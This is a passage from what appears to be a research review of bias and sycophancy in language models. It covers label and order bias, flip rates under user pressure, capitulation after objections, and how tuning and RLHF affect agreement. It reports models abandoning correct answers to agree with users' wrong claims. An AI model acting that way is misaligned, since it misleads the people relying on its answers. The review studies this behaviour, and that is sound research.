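Positive still has the larger share, although the only matching example is labelled Negative. Recency affects the same scores. If the Negative example comes last and its position adds another 1 to its score, its share rises to 71 per cent. This could explain how a single final example outweighed three earlier ones in GPT-3.

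Yu and Ananiadou tested the account by changing the prompts. Removing a "foo" example or moving the "foo" examples further from the question reduced the total attention on "foo" labels. When they removed the contribution of position from the selected heads, attention shifted back towards the earlier examples.

Correcting the heads removed only part of the bias. Strengthening the signal from the rarer label reduced the effect of uneven label counts on accuracy by 22 per cent on average, though in GPT-J it increased the effect on one of the five tasks. Removing the position term reduced the variation in accuracy between example orders by 17 per cent. Much of the bias must therefore come from elsewhere, and Yu and Ananiadou suspect the early layers, where position also affects which information each token collects.

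The account also suggests how size could matter. If a larger model's heads gave the matching Negative example a score of 4 instead of 1, that example would receive 95 per cent of the attention, even against three Positive ones. The model's answer would then depend less on how many examples have each label and more on whether the matching example is labelled correctly. Nobody has established this, and Llama-7B and GPT-J are too close in size to test it.

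### Examples still unsettle some recent models

Li and colleagues measured how five solved examples change option-order bias on MMLU. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in points, between the best and worst letters for the correct answer.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
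| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The examples widened the spread in three models and narrowed it in five. The spread grew most in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B, which use the fewest parameters per token, but DeepSeek-V3.2 went from the steadiest model in the table to one of the less steady ones.

The model may favour one letter because the five example answers are unevenly distributed across the letters. Li and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss the result, but their conclusion instead suggests that an even distribution may make the bias worse. They tested neither explanation. An experimenter could test them by keeping the five questions, moving their correct answers to other letters, and checking whether the letter the model favours changes too. When the examples included written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's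 spread was only 5.5 points, so the form of the examples also matters.

Models can favour one label even when a prompt's examples use both labels equally often. Guo and Yuan gave models alternating examples of two labels and varied the label words while keeping the sentences the same. With eight examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave one label at least 80 per cent of the time for 13 of the 18 scorable word pairs, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B base model did so for 7 of 20. Both models always answered "circle" when the labels were "circle" and "square". A model that always gives the same label scores 50 per cent on a balanced test, so its bias can be mistaken for an inability to do the task.

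A model's preference without any examples predicted the direction of these failures in 73 per cent of cases across five models, three of which were diffusion models. Word frequency did not predict the direction. Where one label was a much more common word than the other, the models favoured the more common one in 7 of 14 cases, which counts against common-token bias as a general explanation. Subtracting each model's average log-odds over all the test questions restored the balance between labels in all 45 failures examined and good accuracy in 36, whereas Zhao and colleagues' correction repaired only 16.

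The order of the examples also mattered. When the labels alternated between "true" and "false", Llama 3 mostly answered "true" after an even number of examples, when the last label was "false", and mostly "false" after an odd number. This is the opposite of recency bias, and is what a model would do if it continued the alternation.

The prompt's wording may matter just as much. Guo and Yuan's Llama 3 scored about 50 per cent on SST-2 with the labels "positive" and "negative", while Krishna Kumar's Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 92.5 per cent with eight correct examples. Krishna Kumar's prompt began by instructing the model to classify the sentiment and used the labels POS and NEG. Guo and Yuan's contained only sentences and labels, so their model had to infer the task from the examples.

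For recent closed models, the closest evidence comes from long conversations. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no verdicts after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Temkit distinguishes this from majority-label bias because the earlier turns are full exchanges, not labelled examples. The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a new verdict by about five percentage points on average. Temkit interprets this as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but the paper reports a negative average on a score where positive means such a pull, so the size of the effect is more reliable than its direction. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's verdict varied even without earlier verdicts.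 It was half as large in GPT-5.2 as in the small GPT-4.1 Nano, but nearly the same in three Claude models of different sizes.

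## Giving way to a user's wrong answer: size and instruction tuning

A user's remark can change a model's answer as easily as the labels in a prompt's examples can. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether larger models are more prone to this. The earliest studies used mainly opinion questions and later ones mainly factual questions, which explains part of the disagreement.

### Agreement on matters of opinion

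In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one prompt, a language researcher called Alice mentions her home state and hobbies, and says she disagrees with the claim that most recent research on text generation is on the wrong track. She then asks for the assistant's view of the claim, with the options "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". Other questions were about politics and philosophy.

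Larger models gave the user's answer more often, even among base models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but not surprising, because internet text contains many discussions between people with similar views.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API Base Models Are Not Sycophantic, at Any Size*, put the questions about language research to OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time, whatever their size. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, agreed 53.7 per cent of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5 per cent. A commenter with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7 per cent. Only the later instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly favoured the user's view.

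Readers of the post proposed several explanations for the discrepancy. A co-author of the Anthropic paper noted that the paper counted how often the user's answer was more probable, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Switching to the paper's method barely changed the results. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", as Anthropic had done, raised davinci to 56.7 per cent and lowered davinci-002 to 52.6. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's base models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not. The most obvious remaining difference is the pretraining data.

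In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's PaLM models followed the same trend Perez had found. On the three sets of opinion questions, agreement with the user rose by 19.8 per cent between 8 and 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 per cent between 62 and 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased agreement at every size, by 26.0 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

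Wei and colleagues had no firm explanation for the effect of size, but they suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. Alice never says "B", so a small model that can't connect her introduction with that option will seem unswayed by her opinion.

### Why facts may behave differently

An opinion question has no true answer to counter the influence of the user's view. When Wei and colleagues removed the user's views from the prompts, the models showed no overall preference for the answers those users would have liked, so even a slight influence can raise agreement above 50 per cent. On a factual question, the influence has to outweigh what the model learned in training, and larger models have usually learned more. Larger models could therefore agree with users' opinions more often but switch to their wrong factual answers less often, even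 if the influence were equally strong at every size.

Wei and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected almost all of them. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too, even those that had rejected the sums without the user's opinion. The test can't separate the effect of the user's stated belief from that of the claimed expertise, because the prompt combined them. It also can't separate the effects of size and tuning, because the paper reports results only for tuned models.

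Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-PaLM further on statements whose truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, after removing statements the model had judged wrongly on its own. The larger models then rejected the false sums whatever the user said, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with all of them. It may have known too little for the training to work. Every sum in the test was false, however, so a model that had only learned to disagree would also have scored perfectly.

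### Eight ways to endorse a false answer

De Marez and colleagues tested the effects of model size, tuning and type of pressure in one experiment. They used 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters from six families (OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2). The questions came from PlausibleQA, which lists several believable wrong answers for each question. Each prompt included the true answer and one of five wrong ones as options. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options to cancel order bias.

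Two filters restricted the test to questions a model could answer correctly. Without any pressure, the model had to prefer the true answer to the false one. It also had to give the right answer at least once when it answered the question 20 times in its own words. Most questions that passed the second filter did so by a wide margin, with a median of 19 correct answers out of 20, and only 6.6 per cent passed with just one. About 147,000 observations remained.

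Eight of the 13 kinds of added text endorsed the false answer. Four of these stated the user's own belief, with increasing certainty. The other five were controls that gave social context without endorsing an answer. In four of the controls, the user was a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, and in the fifth, the user offered a reward without saying for what. The table shows how often the true answer was given up, averaged over all 56 models.

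| Added text | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert endorses the false answer | 55 |
| User is very sure of it | 47 |
| A random person endorses it | 46 |
| User is fairly sure of it | 34 |
| User offers money for it | 33 |
| User is fairly unsure of it | 24 |
| Majority opinion favours it | 21 |
| User is very unsure of it | 17 |
| Any of the five controls | under 1 |

The ranking was similar in most models, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between each model's ranking and the overall one. A random person was more than twice as persuasive as a majority.

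The controls show that a user's status alone doesn't cause flips, but none of them points to the false answer, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the user endorsing it. Merely mentioning the answer could account for some of the flips, as in Yao and colleagues' control. But mention alone can't explain why a very sure user caused almost three times as many flips as a very unsure one, since both named the false answer.

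### Tuning helps large models more reliably than small ones

De Marez and colleagues compared models by their worst flip rate, which is the rate under the type of pressure that affected each model most. Across 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, tuning lowered this rate in 17 pairs and raised it in six. Five of those six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B.

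The effect of tuning depends on the size of the model. The tuned version had a statistically significant advantage among pairs above 7 billion parameters, but not among smaller ones. When tuning made a smaller model worse, it typically raised the worst flip rate by 42 points, whereas a typical improvement was 9 points.

The 7-billion-parameter mark is the middle of the sample rather than a natural boundary. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 were the only families in which the effect of tuning switched just once, from harmful to helpful, as size increased. In the other four families it switched back and forth, so someone choosing a small model has to test it.

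On identical questions under the same pressure, tuned models flipped in 16.3 per cent of cases and base models in 23.3 per cent. This 7-point difference held up when De Marez and colleagues allowed for the small number of distinct questions (87), but not when they treated the 23 model pairs as a sample of all possible models, because the direction of the effect varies with size. The average may therefore not apply to other models.

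The benefit came mainly from larger margins. Tuning raised the typical margin by 10.75 logits. Measured in standard deviations of each model's own margins, the typical margin still rose by 1.10, while the push showed no clear change.

Tuning lowered flip rates by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, by 6.3 points for endorsements by others and by only 0.7 points for bribes. If tuning mainly adds margin, it should help against every kind of pressure, so the small gain under bribery needs explaining. Tuned models kept the true answer in 327 bribery cases where the base model had flipped, but flipped in 301 where the base model had kept it. The margin on the typical question had grown much larger, but questions with small margins changed in both directions.

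Small models probably fail to benefit from instruction tuning because its effects on margin and push are both less favourable than in larger models. At 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning added little margin and increased the push by about 0.9 standard deviations. When De Marez and colleagues simulated flips with the same average margin and push for base and tuned models at each size, the share of variation between models explained by the interaction between size and tuning fell by about 80 per cent.

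### The prompt format can reverse the comparison

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) also compared base and tuned models on questions that both answered correctly without a cue. The cues included a user's suggestion, a false earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and a solved example with the wrong label. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed to the suggested option.

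| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Base, chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

Plain text is a fairer test of tuning than chat format because both the base and tuned versions can handle it. In plain text, tuning significantly reduced flips to the user's wrong answer in four models, and it helped the larger Gemma 2 model far more than the smaller one. In chat format, tuning seems to create the tendency to give way in four of the six models, but the base versions of those four answered only 11 to 16 per cent of the questions correctly in that format even without a cue, which left between 31 and 51 questions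 per model for the comparison.

OLMo 2 7B is an exception, as it flipped more often after tuning even in plain text. De Marez and colleagues, by contrast, found no harm from tuning in OLMo 2 above 4 billion parameters. The increase may be a chance result, because it was no longer statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the written answers instead of the logits. It could also come from the wider range of cues.

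### Larger base models know more but flip about as often

De Marez and colleagues measured the effect of size by comparing the smallest and largest models in each family on questions both had answered correctly. The table gives the median changes in logits, which is why the first two rows don't add up exactly to the third.

| Change from smallest to largest model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without pressure | +2.88 | +7.68 |
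| Effect of the changed push | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

A negative number in the second row means that the larger model loses more of its margin under the same pressure. Larger base models gained margin but became slightly easier to sway, while larger tuned models gained nearly three times as much margin and became harder to sway.

Flip rates reflected only the second trend. In instruction-tuned models, they fell as model size increased, whether the margins were small or large relative to the model's other margins, with rank correlations of −0.70 or stronger. Base models showed no significant trend with size.

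On identical questions, however, the largest base models did better than the flat trend suggests. They kept the true answer in 716 cases where the smallest flipped, and flipped in only 129 cases where the smallest kept it. The choice of questions may partly explain the flat trend. The trend is based on questions sorted by each model's own margins, and more questions pass the filters for a larger model, including some it can probably only just answer.

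*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models abandoned correct answers less often, as did the tuned models above. In most families, larger models were also more likely to correct a wrong answer when the user's opinion was right. A general resistance to changing answers can't explain both results, because it would make models accept fewer corrections. But larger models were not consistently better at correcting an error when the user endorsed a wrong answer.

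### Little extra firmness from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The largest models in De Marez and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues included larger models in a control experiment on MMLU, which used Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. Size made little difference to how firmly the base models held their answers, whose typical lead stayed between 2 and 5 logits at every size.

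Tuning mattered much more than size. In plain text, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a lead of 3.5 logits, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter tuned model. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model also had a smaller lead than the 7-billion-parameter tuned model.

The push did not shrink in larger models either. "I think the answer is X" moved the Llama models by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes and the Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 logits at every size. Among the tuned Qwen2.5 models, the push was greatest at 32 and 72 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter version was an odd exception, moving by only 0.75 logits in plain text, against a lead of 10.4.

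Size did change whose opinion had the most influence. In the smallest Qwen2.5 base model, the user's statement pushed the answer 0.5 logits more than a professor's did, while in the largest it pushed 0.5 logits less. In the tuned versions, the user's push was 0.25 logits greater than the professor's in the smallest model and 1.8 logits smaller in the largest. Warnings about a source also had more effect in larger tuned models. In chat format, describing a source as almost always wrong reduced its push by 0.2 logits in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 3.6 to 4.3 logits in the larger ones. Such a warning did not clearly reduce the push in base models of any size.

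These results partly conflict with De Marez and colleagues' finding that base models gain margin as they grow. The main reason is probably that De Marez and colleagues start with very small models, while Yao and colleagues start at 7 billion parameters, by which point most of the gain may already have occurred. A typical gain of 2.88 logits over the whole range would also fit within a band of 2 to 5 logits.

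Measured firmness also depends on which wrong answer the right one is compared with. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues measured the lead over the second-placed of four answer letters, whereas De Marez and colleagues measured the lead over one given wrong answer. For example, a small model might give the right answer a logit of 5 and the wrong ones 4, 1 and 0, while a larger model gives the same answers 5, 4, −2 and −3. The lead over the second-placed answer is 1 in both models, but the average lead over a wrong answer rises from 3.3 to 5.3. A model can therefore become much better at rejecting poor options without becoming firmer by Yao and colleagues' measure.

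The questions also differed. De Marez and colleagues used facts that both models in a comparison already knew, and the models could recall most of these facts almost every time. MMLU includes many questions that require reasoning, and the firmness figures in Yao and colleagues' main experiments include questions the model got wrong. Running both sets of questions on the Qwen2.5 models below 7 billion parameters would show which of these differences matters most.

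The disagreement about tuned models is harder to resolve. De Marez and colleagues found that a user's wrong answer swayed larger models less, while Yao and colleagues found the strongest effects in two of the largest Qwen2.5 models. The starting size may matter here too, because the smallest tuned models in De Marez and colleagues' study were unusually easy to sway. A comparison that starts with them can show an improvement that doesn't continue above 7 billion parameters.

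### Would a larger margin prevent flips?

In all these studies, a model is more likely to flip on questions where its margin is small. Yao and colleagues found that the margin grew several-fold from a model's least to its most firmly held answers, while the push from a user's opinion varied by a factor of two or three at most, so flips were much rarer among the firmest answers. Gupta and colleagues found a weaker relationship across their four kinds of cue. When a question that flipped is compared with one that didn't, the flipped question had the lower initial confidence 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

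Models can still give way when they are highly confident. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies objections raised after a model has answered, found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model was nearly undecided than when it was certain. In the models that gave way most, questions the model was certain about still accounted for about half of the total effect.

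Even if the margin predicts flips, changing it may not prevent them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues raised and lowered confidence directly. They averaged a model's internal vectors over questions it was confident about, then subtracted the average over questions it was unsure about to get a "confidence direction". Adding more or less of this direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, changes its confidence without retraining.

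The experiment was usable in 13 combinations of model and layer, from four model families, where steering measurably changed confidence and left at least 85 per cent of answers correct. Higher confidence went with fewer flips in seven of the 13 and more flips in six, about what chance would give. At one layer of the tuned Gemma 2 9B model, steering changed confidence by up to 41 percentage points, but the flip rate moved by at most 3 points. At one layer of the base version, however, raising confidence from 21 to 33 points lowered the flip rate from 70 to 55 per cent.

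Even the successes may not be due to confidence. As controls, Gupta and colleagues steered four of the usable settings along random directions and along directions built from shuffled labels. The confidence direction usually affected flips more than the controls did, but it also changed confidence more. In three of the four settings, at least one control direction had as much effect on flips relative to its change in confidence.

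This seems to contradict De Marez and colleagues' account, in which larger margins are the main benefit of tuning. But by definition, a higher margin with an unchanged push must prevent some flips if any answers are close enough to the threshold. If the number of flips doesn't fall, either the push has also grown or the margin has risen on questions whose answers weren't close to the threshold. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways of raising the same margin.

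| | Margin | Push | Margin after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| All logits doubled | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| More support for the true answer only | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both changes raise the model's probability for the true answer from 73 to 88 per cent when there is no cue, but only the second keeps the answer from flipping. If the confidence direction mostly sharpens all of a model's preferences, it will raise confidence without protecting the answer. Measuring the cue's push in log-odds during steering would test this.

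Tuning must do more than sharpen the model's outputs, since the margin gain remained after De Marez and colleagues adjusted for the larger logits. But their calculation divides an observed difference into margin and push, so it doesn't show what raising the margin alone would do. Gupta and colleagues did intervene, but only with one particular direction per layer. Raising confidence artificially in this way didn't work, though better knowledge of the facts still might.

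Another of their results has the same limitation. Across 207 combinations of open model and cue, the flip rate followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the margin remaining after the cue. Knowing whether a model was base or tuned added almost nothing to the prediction of the flip rate. This fits the threshold account, but the remaining margin comes from the same probabilities that determine whether the answer flips, so a close relationship is almost guaranteed.

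Yao and colleagues note that large margins also make a model harder to correct when it is wrong, just as they make it harder to mislead when it is right. The released models in their study typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 89 and 100 per cent, well above their accuracy. De Marez and colleagues warn that methods for reducing such overconfidence could make a model easier to mislead by shrinking its margins. Measuring the model's accuracy and calibration would not reveal this change.

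## Which stage of training makes models agree with users

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, to find out which stage makes models agree with users. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 come with a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, while Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral come only as a base model and a finished assistant. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant share a base model.

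### Base models already respond to who is speaking

In the first experiment, Yao and colleagues put one sentence naming a wrong option before each question. They wrote 40 such sentences, varying the speaker (the user, a professor, a stranger, or the author of a note left on a desk), the speaker's reliability and the strength of the wording. They then measured how far these sentences pushed the model toward the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without them.

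The base models already gave some sources more weight than others. A stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as a sentence that only mentioned the option, while a professor's statement or the user's own opinion moved the answer about one logit further toward that option. Oddly, a professor who "said" the answer was B had more influence than one who "insisted" on it, but a user who insisted had more influence than either.

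Yao and colleagues tested whether post-training changes the ranking by checking ten comparisons, such as the professor against the unreliable stranger, in five pairs of base and released models on four datasets. The direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases. They chose the ten comparisons themselves, and three of them only compare a claim with a bare mention, which is an easy ranking to preserve. But if a model had learned to give professors more weight during post-training, several of the other comparisons would have changed direction.

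The effects changed more in size than in order. In the base models, the strongest sentence shifted the answer by only one or two logits more than the weakest. This gap grew several-fold in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where a professor's or user's opinion shifted the answer by two to four logits more than a mention did. It barely grew in Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. Deference therefore seems to begin in pretraining, and its later strength depends on how the developer trains the model after that.

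### Giving up an answer after an objection

Capitulation followed a different pattern. In the second experiment, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or naming another option.

Yao and colleagues again sorted the questions into fifths by the model's margin. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral abandoned at most 20 per cent of their correct answers in any fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in the two fifths with the smallest margins. They abandoned almost none in the fifth with the largest margins. The released versions abandoned more than half of their correct answers in the fifth with the smallest margins, and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of them. In the fifth with the largest margins, the released versions still abandoned between 6 and 52 per cent.

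Capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which suggests that preference optimization did not introduce it. Preference optimization then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 capitulation increased at each later stage.

The evidence that supervised fine-tuning creates capitulation comes from a single lineage, the step from the Llama 3.1 base model to Tülu 3, because only there was capitulation measured both before and after. OLMo 2's starting level is unknown because its base model gave no usable second answers, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral have no intermediate checkpoints. Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and others, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way to a bare challenge about half the time, and Blank and others, who found that capitulation grew mainly during preference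 optimization. Huang and Cai also found capitulation before post-training, though they tested moral verdicts instead of factual answers.

Models switched more often when an objection named an alternative. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the post-trained models switched to B on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61 to 100 per cent. They switched even when their original answer had a large margin. After each stage of post-training, OLMo 2 switched on every question in the fifth with the largest margins, and the released Mistral and Llama 3.1 models switched on nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would keep its large-margin answers more often.

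Two models don't fit the claim that post-training causes this compliance. The Llama 3.1 base model already changed its answer on about half of the questions at every margin. The released Qwen2.5 model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

### Why base models seemed immune to cues

In July 2026, three months before that study, Gupta and colleagues reported that most base models rarely follow misleading cues. Across seven kinds of cue, the base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 flipped 62, 95 and 280 times, while each of their tuned versions flipped more than 5,000 times. Llama 3.1 showed the widest gap. Only Qwen2.5 flipped more often before tuning, about 5,580 times compared with about 3,680 after. Gupta and colleagues concluded that susceptibility to these cues depends largely on tuning. They suggested that Qwen2.5 may be an exception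 because its developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it.

Base and tuned models received the same prompts, so only their weights differed. However, the prompts were designed for assistants, and the counts don't adjust for questions that a base model couldn't answer in that format. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also reported rates among questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. These rates rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

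The same study found a hint that base models do detect the user's opinion. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the prompts on which the tuned models had changed or kept their answers, then tried to tell the two groups of prompts apart using the base models' internal vectors. When the prompts included a user's suggestion, their method ranked a prompt that had changed the answer above one that had not 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Without the suggestion the figure was 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the questions explains little of the result. For the other kinds of cue, the figure was almost the same with or without the cue.

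In October, Gupta and colleagues reached a different conclusion after comparing prompt formats. They found that most base models follow cues in plain text, and that four of the six had seemed immune to cues in chat format largely because they failed to do the task.

Yao and colleagues, however, found that chat format made little difference. For most of their base models it changed the typical margin by less than half a logit, and it never changed any sentence's effect by more than 1.3 logits. The likely reason is that they started the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which a text predictor can continue with a letter even if it hasn't learned what a chat turn is. Gupta and colleagues describe an answer marker only for their plain-text prompts. Running the same chat prompts with and without "Answer:" would test this explanation, but neither team did so.

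The format may also affect the evidence on capitulation, because Yao and colleagues ran their two-turn conversations only in chat format. A base model could keep its answer because it doesn't treat the user's turn as a conversation partner's objection. Presenting the same exchange as a plain-text transcript would test this explanation.

### Two hundred ordinary examples are enough

Gupta and colleagues next asked how much training a base model needs before it follows cues in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model for only 50 steps on about 200 generic examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a cue. They used low-rank adapters, a low-compute method that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices.

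The test used 400 prompts whose cues had misled Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. The fine-tuned models chose the suggested wrong option on 86 to 94 per cent of these prompts, depending on which examples they were trained on. The Tülu 3 model, which had full supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 examples, chose it on 80 per cent, and the base model on roughly 20 per cent. Even training on 200 examples about computer code raised the base model's rate to between 81 and 91 per cent.

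These percentages include questions that the model couldn't answer correctly even without the cue. The briefly trained models got only 48 to 54 per cent of the uncued questions right, compared with 73 per cent for the full model, so they would have got some of the cued questions wrong anyway. On a second set of prompts, chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 47 percentage points in both the briefly trained and the fully trained model. Gemma 2 2B gave similar results.

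Some of the effect appears without any training beyond pretraining. The table shows results for the Llama 3.1 base model when its prompt began with eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant. The second column of figures counts flips only among questions the model answered correctly without the cue.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct without cue (%) | Flips (%) | Questions that could flip |
|---|---|---|---|
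| Base, plain text | 48 | 77 | 183 |
| Base, chat format | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Base, chat format, after eight exchanges | 25 | 46 | 97 |
| Base, chat format, same exchanges without turn markers | 14 | 0 | 53 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, chat format | 56 | 63 | 216 |

The exchanges had the most effect when special markers divided them into turns. On 41 questions that the base model answered correctly with either version, it changed its answer on 19 after reading the marked exchanges and on none after the unmarked ones. Those 41 questions are variants of only 11. In the same comparison, Gemma 2 2B changed 7 answers after the marked exchanges and none after the unmarked ones.

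Nothing in this training rewarded agreement, and the examples did not need to include users who were wrong. The base model already followed cues in plain text, more often than the fine-tuned model did in chat format. Learning to answer in chat turns seems to have carried that habit into the new format, along with the ability to answer at all. The team also found that copying the base model's weights for the relevant attention heads into a tuned model barely changes how often it defers to the user, which fits this explanation.

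### The effect of cues grows during reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues also compared checkpoints from just after preference optimization with the final ones, which had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option, and the table shows the change in that effect in percentage points. The mild suggestions include hedged guesses and admissions of ignorance. The standard cues are the four kinds in the team's comparison of prompt formats.

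| Model | Mild suggestions | Standard cues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.1 | not tested |

Four more tests, on arithmetic problems and two other kinds of cue, all showed increases. In total, the effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models' confidence without a cue did not reliably fall, so a loss of confidence doesn't explain the change.

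Tülu 3 70B is the only model without an increase, but this is weak evidence that large models are unaffected. Reinforcement learning changed its weights only 1/45 as much as those of the 8-billion-parameter version, so any effect would be hard to see. A 70-billion-parameter model trained more heavily with reinforcement learning could behave like the smaller ones.

The increase also does not always involve the user's suggestion. In Tülu 3 8B, the effect of a wrongly labelled example grew by 13.2 points, while the effect of the standard user suggestion changed by 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In OLMo 2 7B, the effect of the user's suggestion grew by 4.2 points.

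The growth in cue-following at this stage is surprising because the stage's rewards don't depend on human judges. Tülu 3's rewards for following instructions about form might make a model more responsive to everything in a prompt, but Gupta and colleagues did not test that. The result also may not hold for other training recipes. Meta's assistant, built from the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, was about 15 points less affected by cues than Tülu's final version.

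### What human judges reward

None of this clears preference optimization, which can add to a tendency that earlier stages produced. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the incentive in the data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's collection of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human choice with

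$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}},$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature.

The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user was one of many modest advantages.

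Its influence is easier to see when agreement and truth conflict. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In 95 per cent of cases, the model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked each false response from 4,096 attempts for its high score, so these rates apply to unusually convincing falsehoods. Human judges without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

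Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to their wrong answers. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers suspected that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contributed.

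### When optimization increases agreement

A theorem helps to explain the mixed results. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that seeks a high reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With perfect optimization, the new probability of a response $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

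where $r(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of optimization and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

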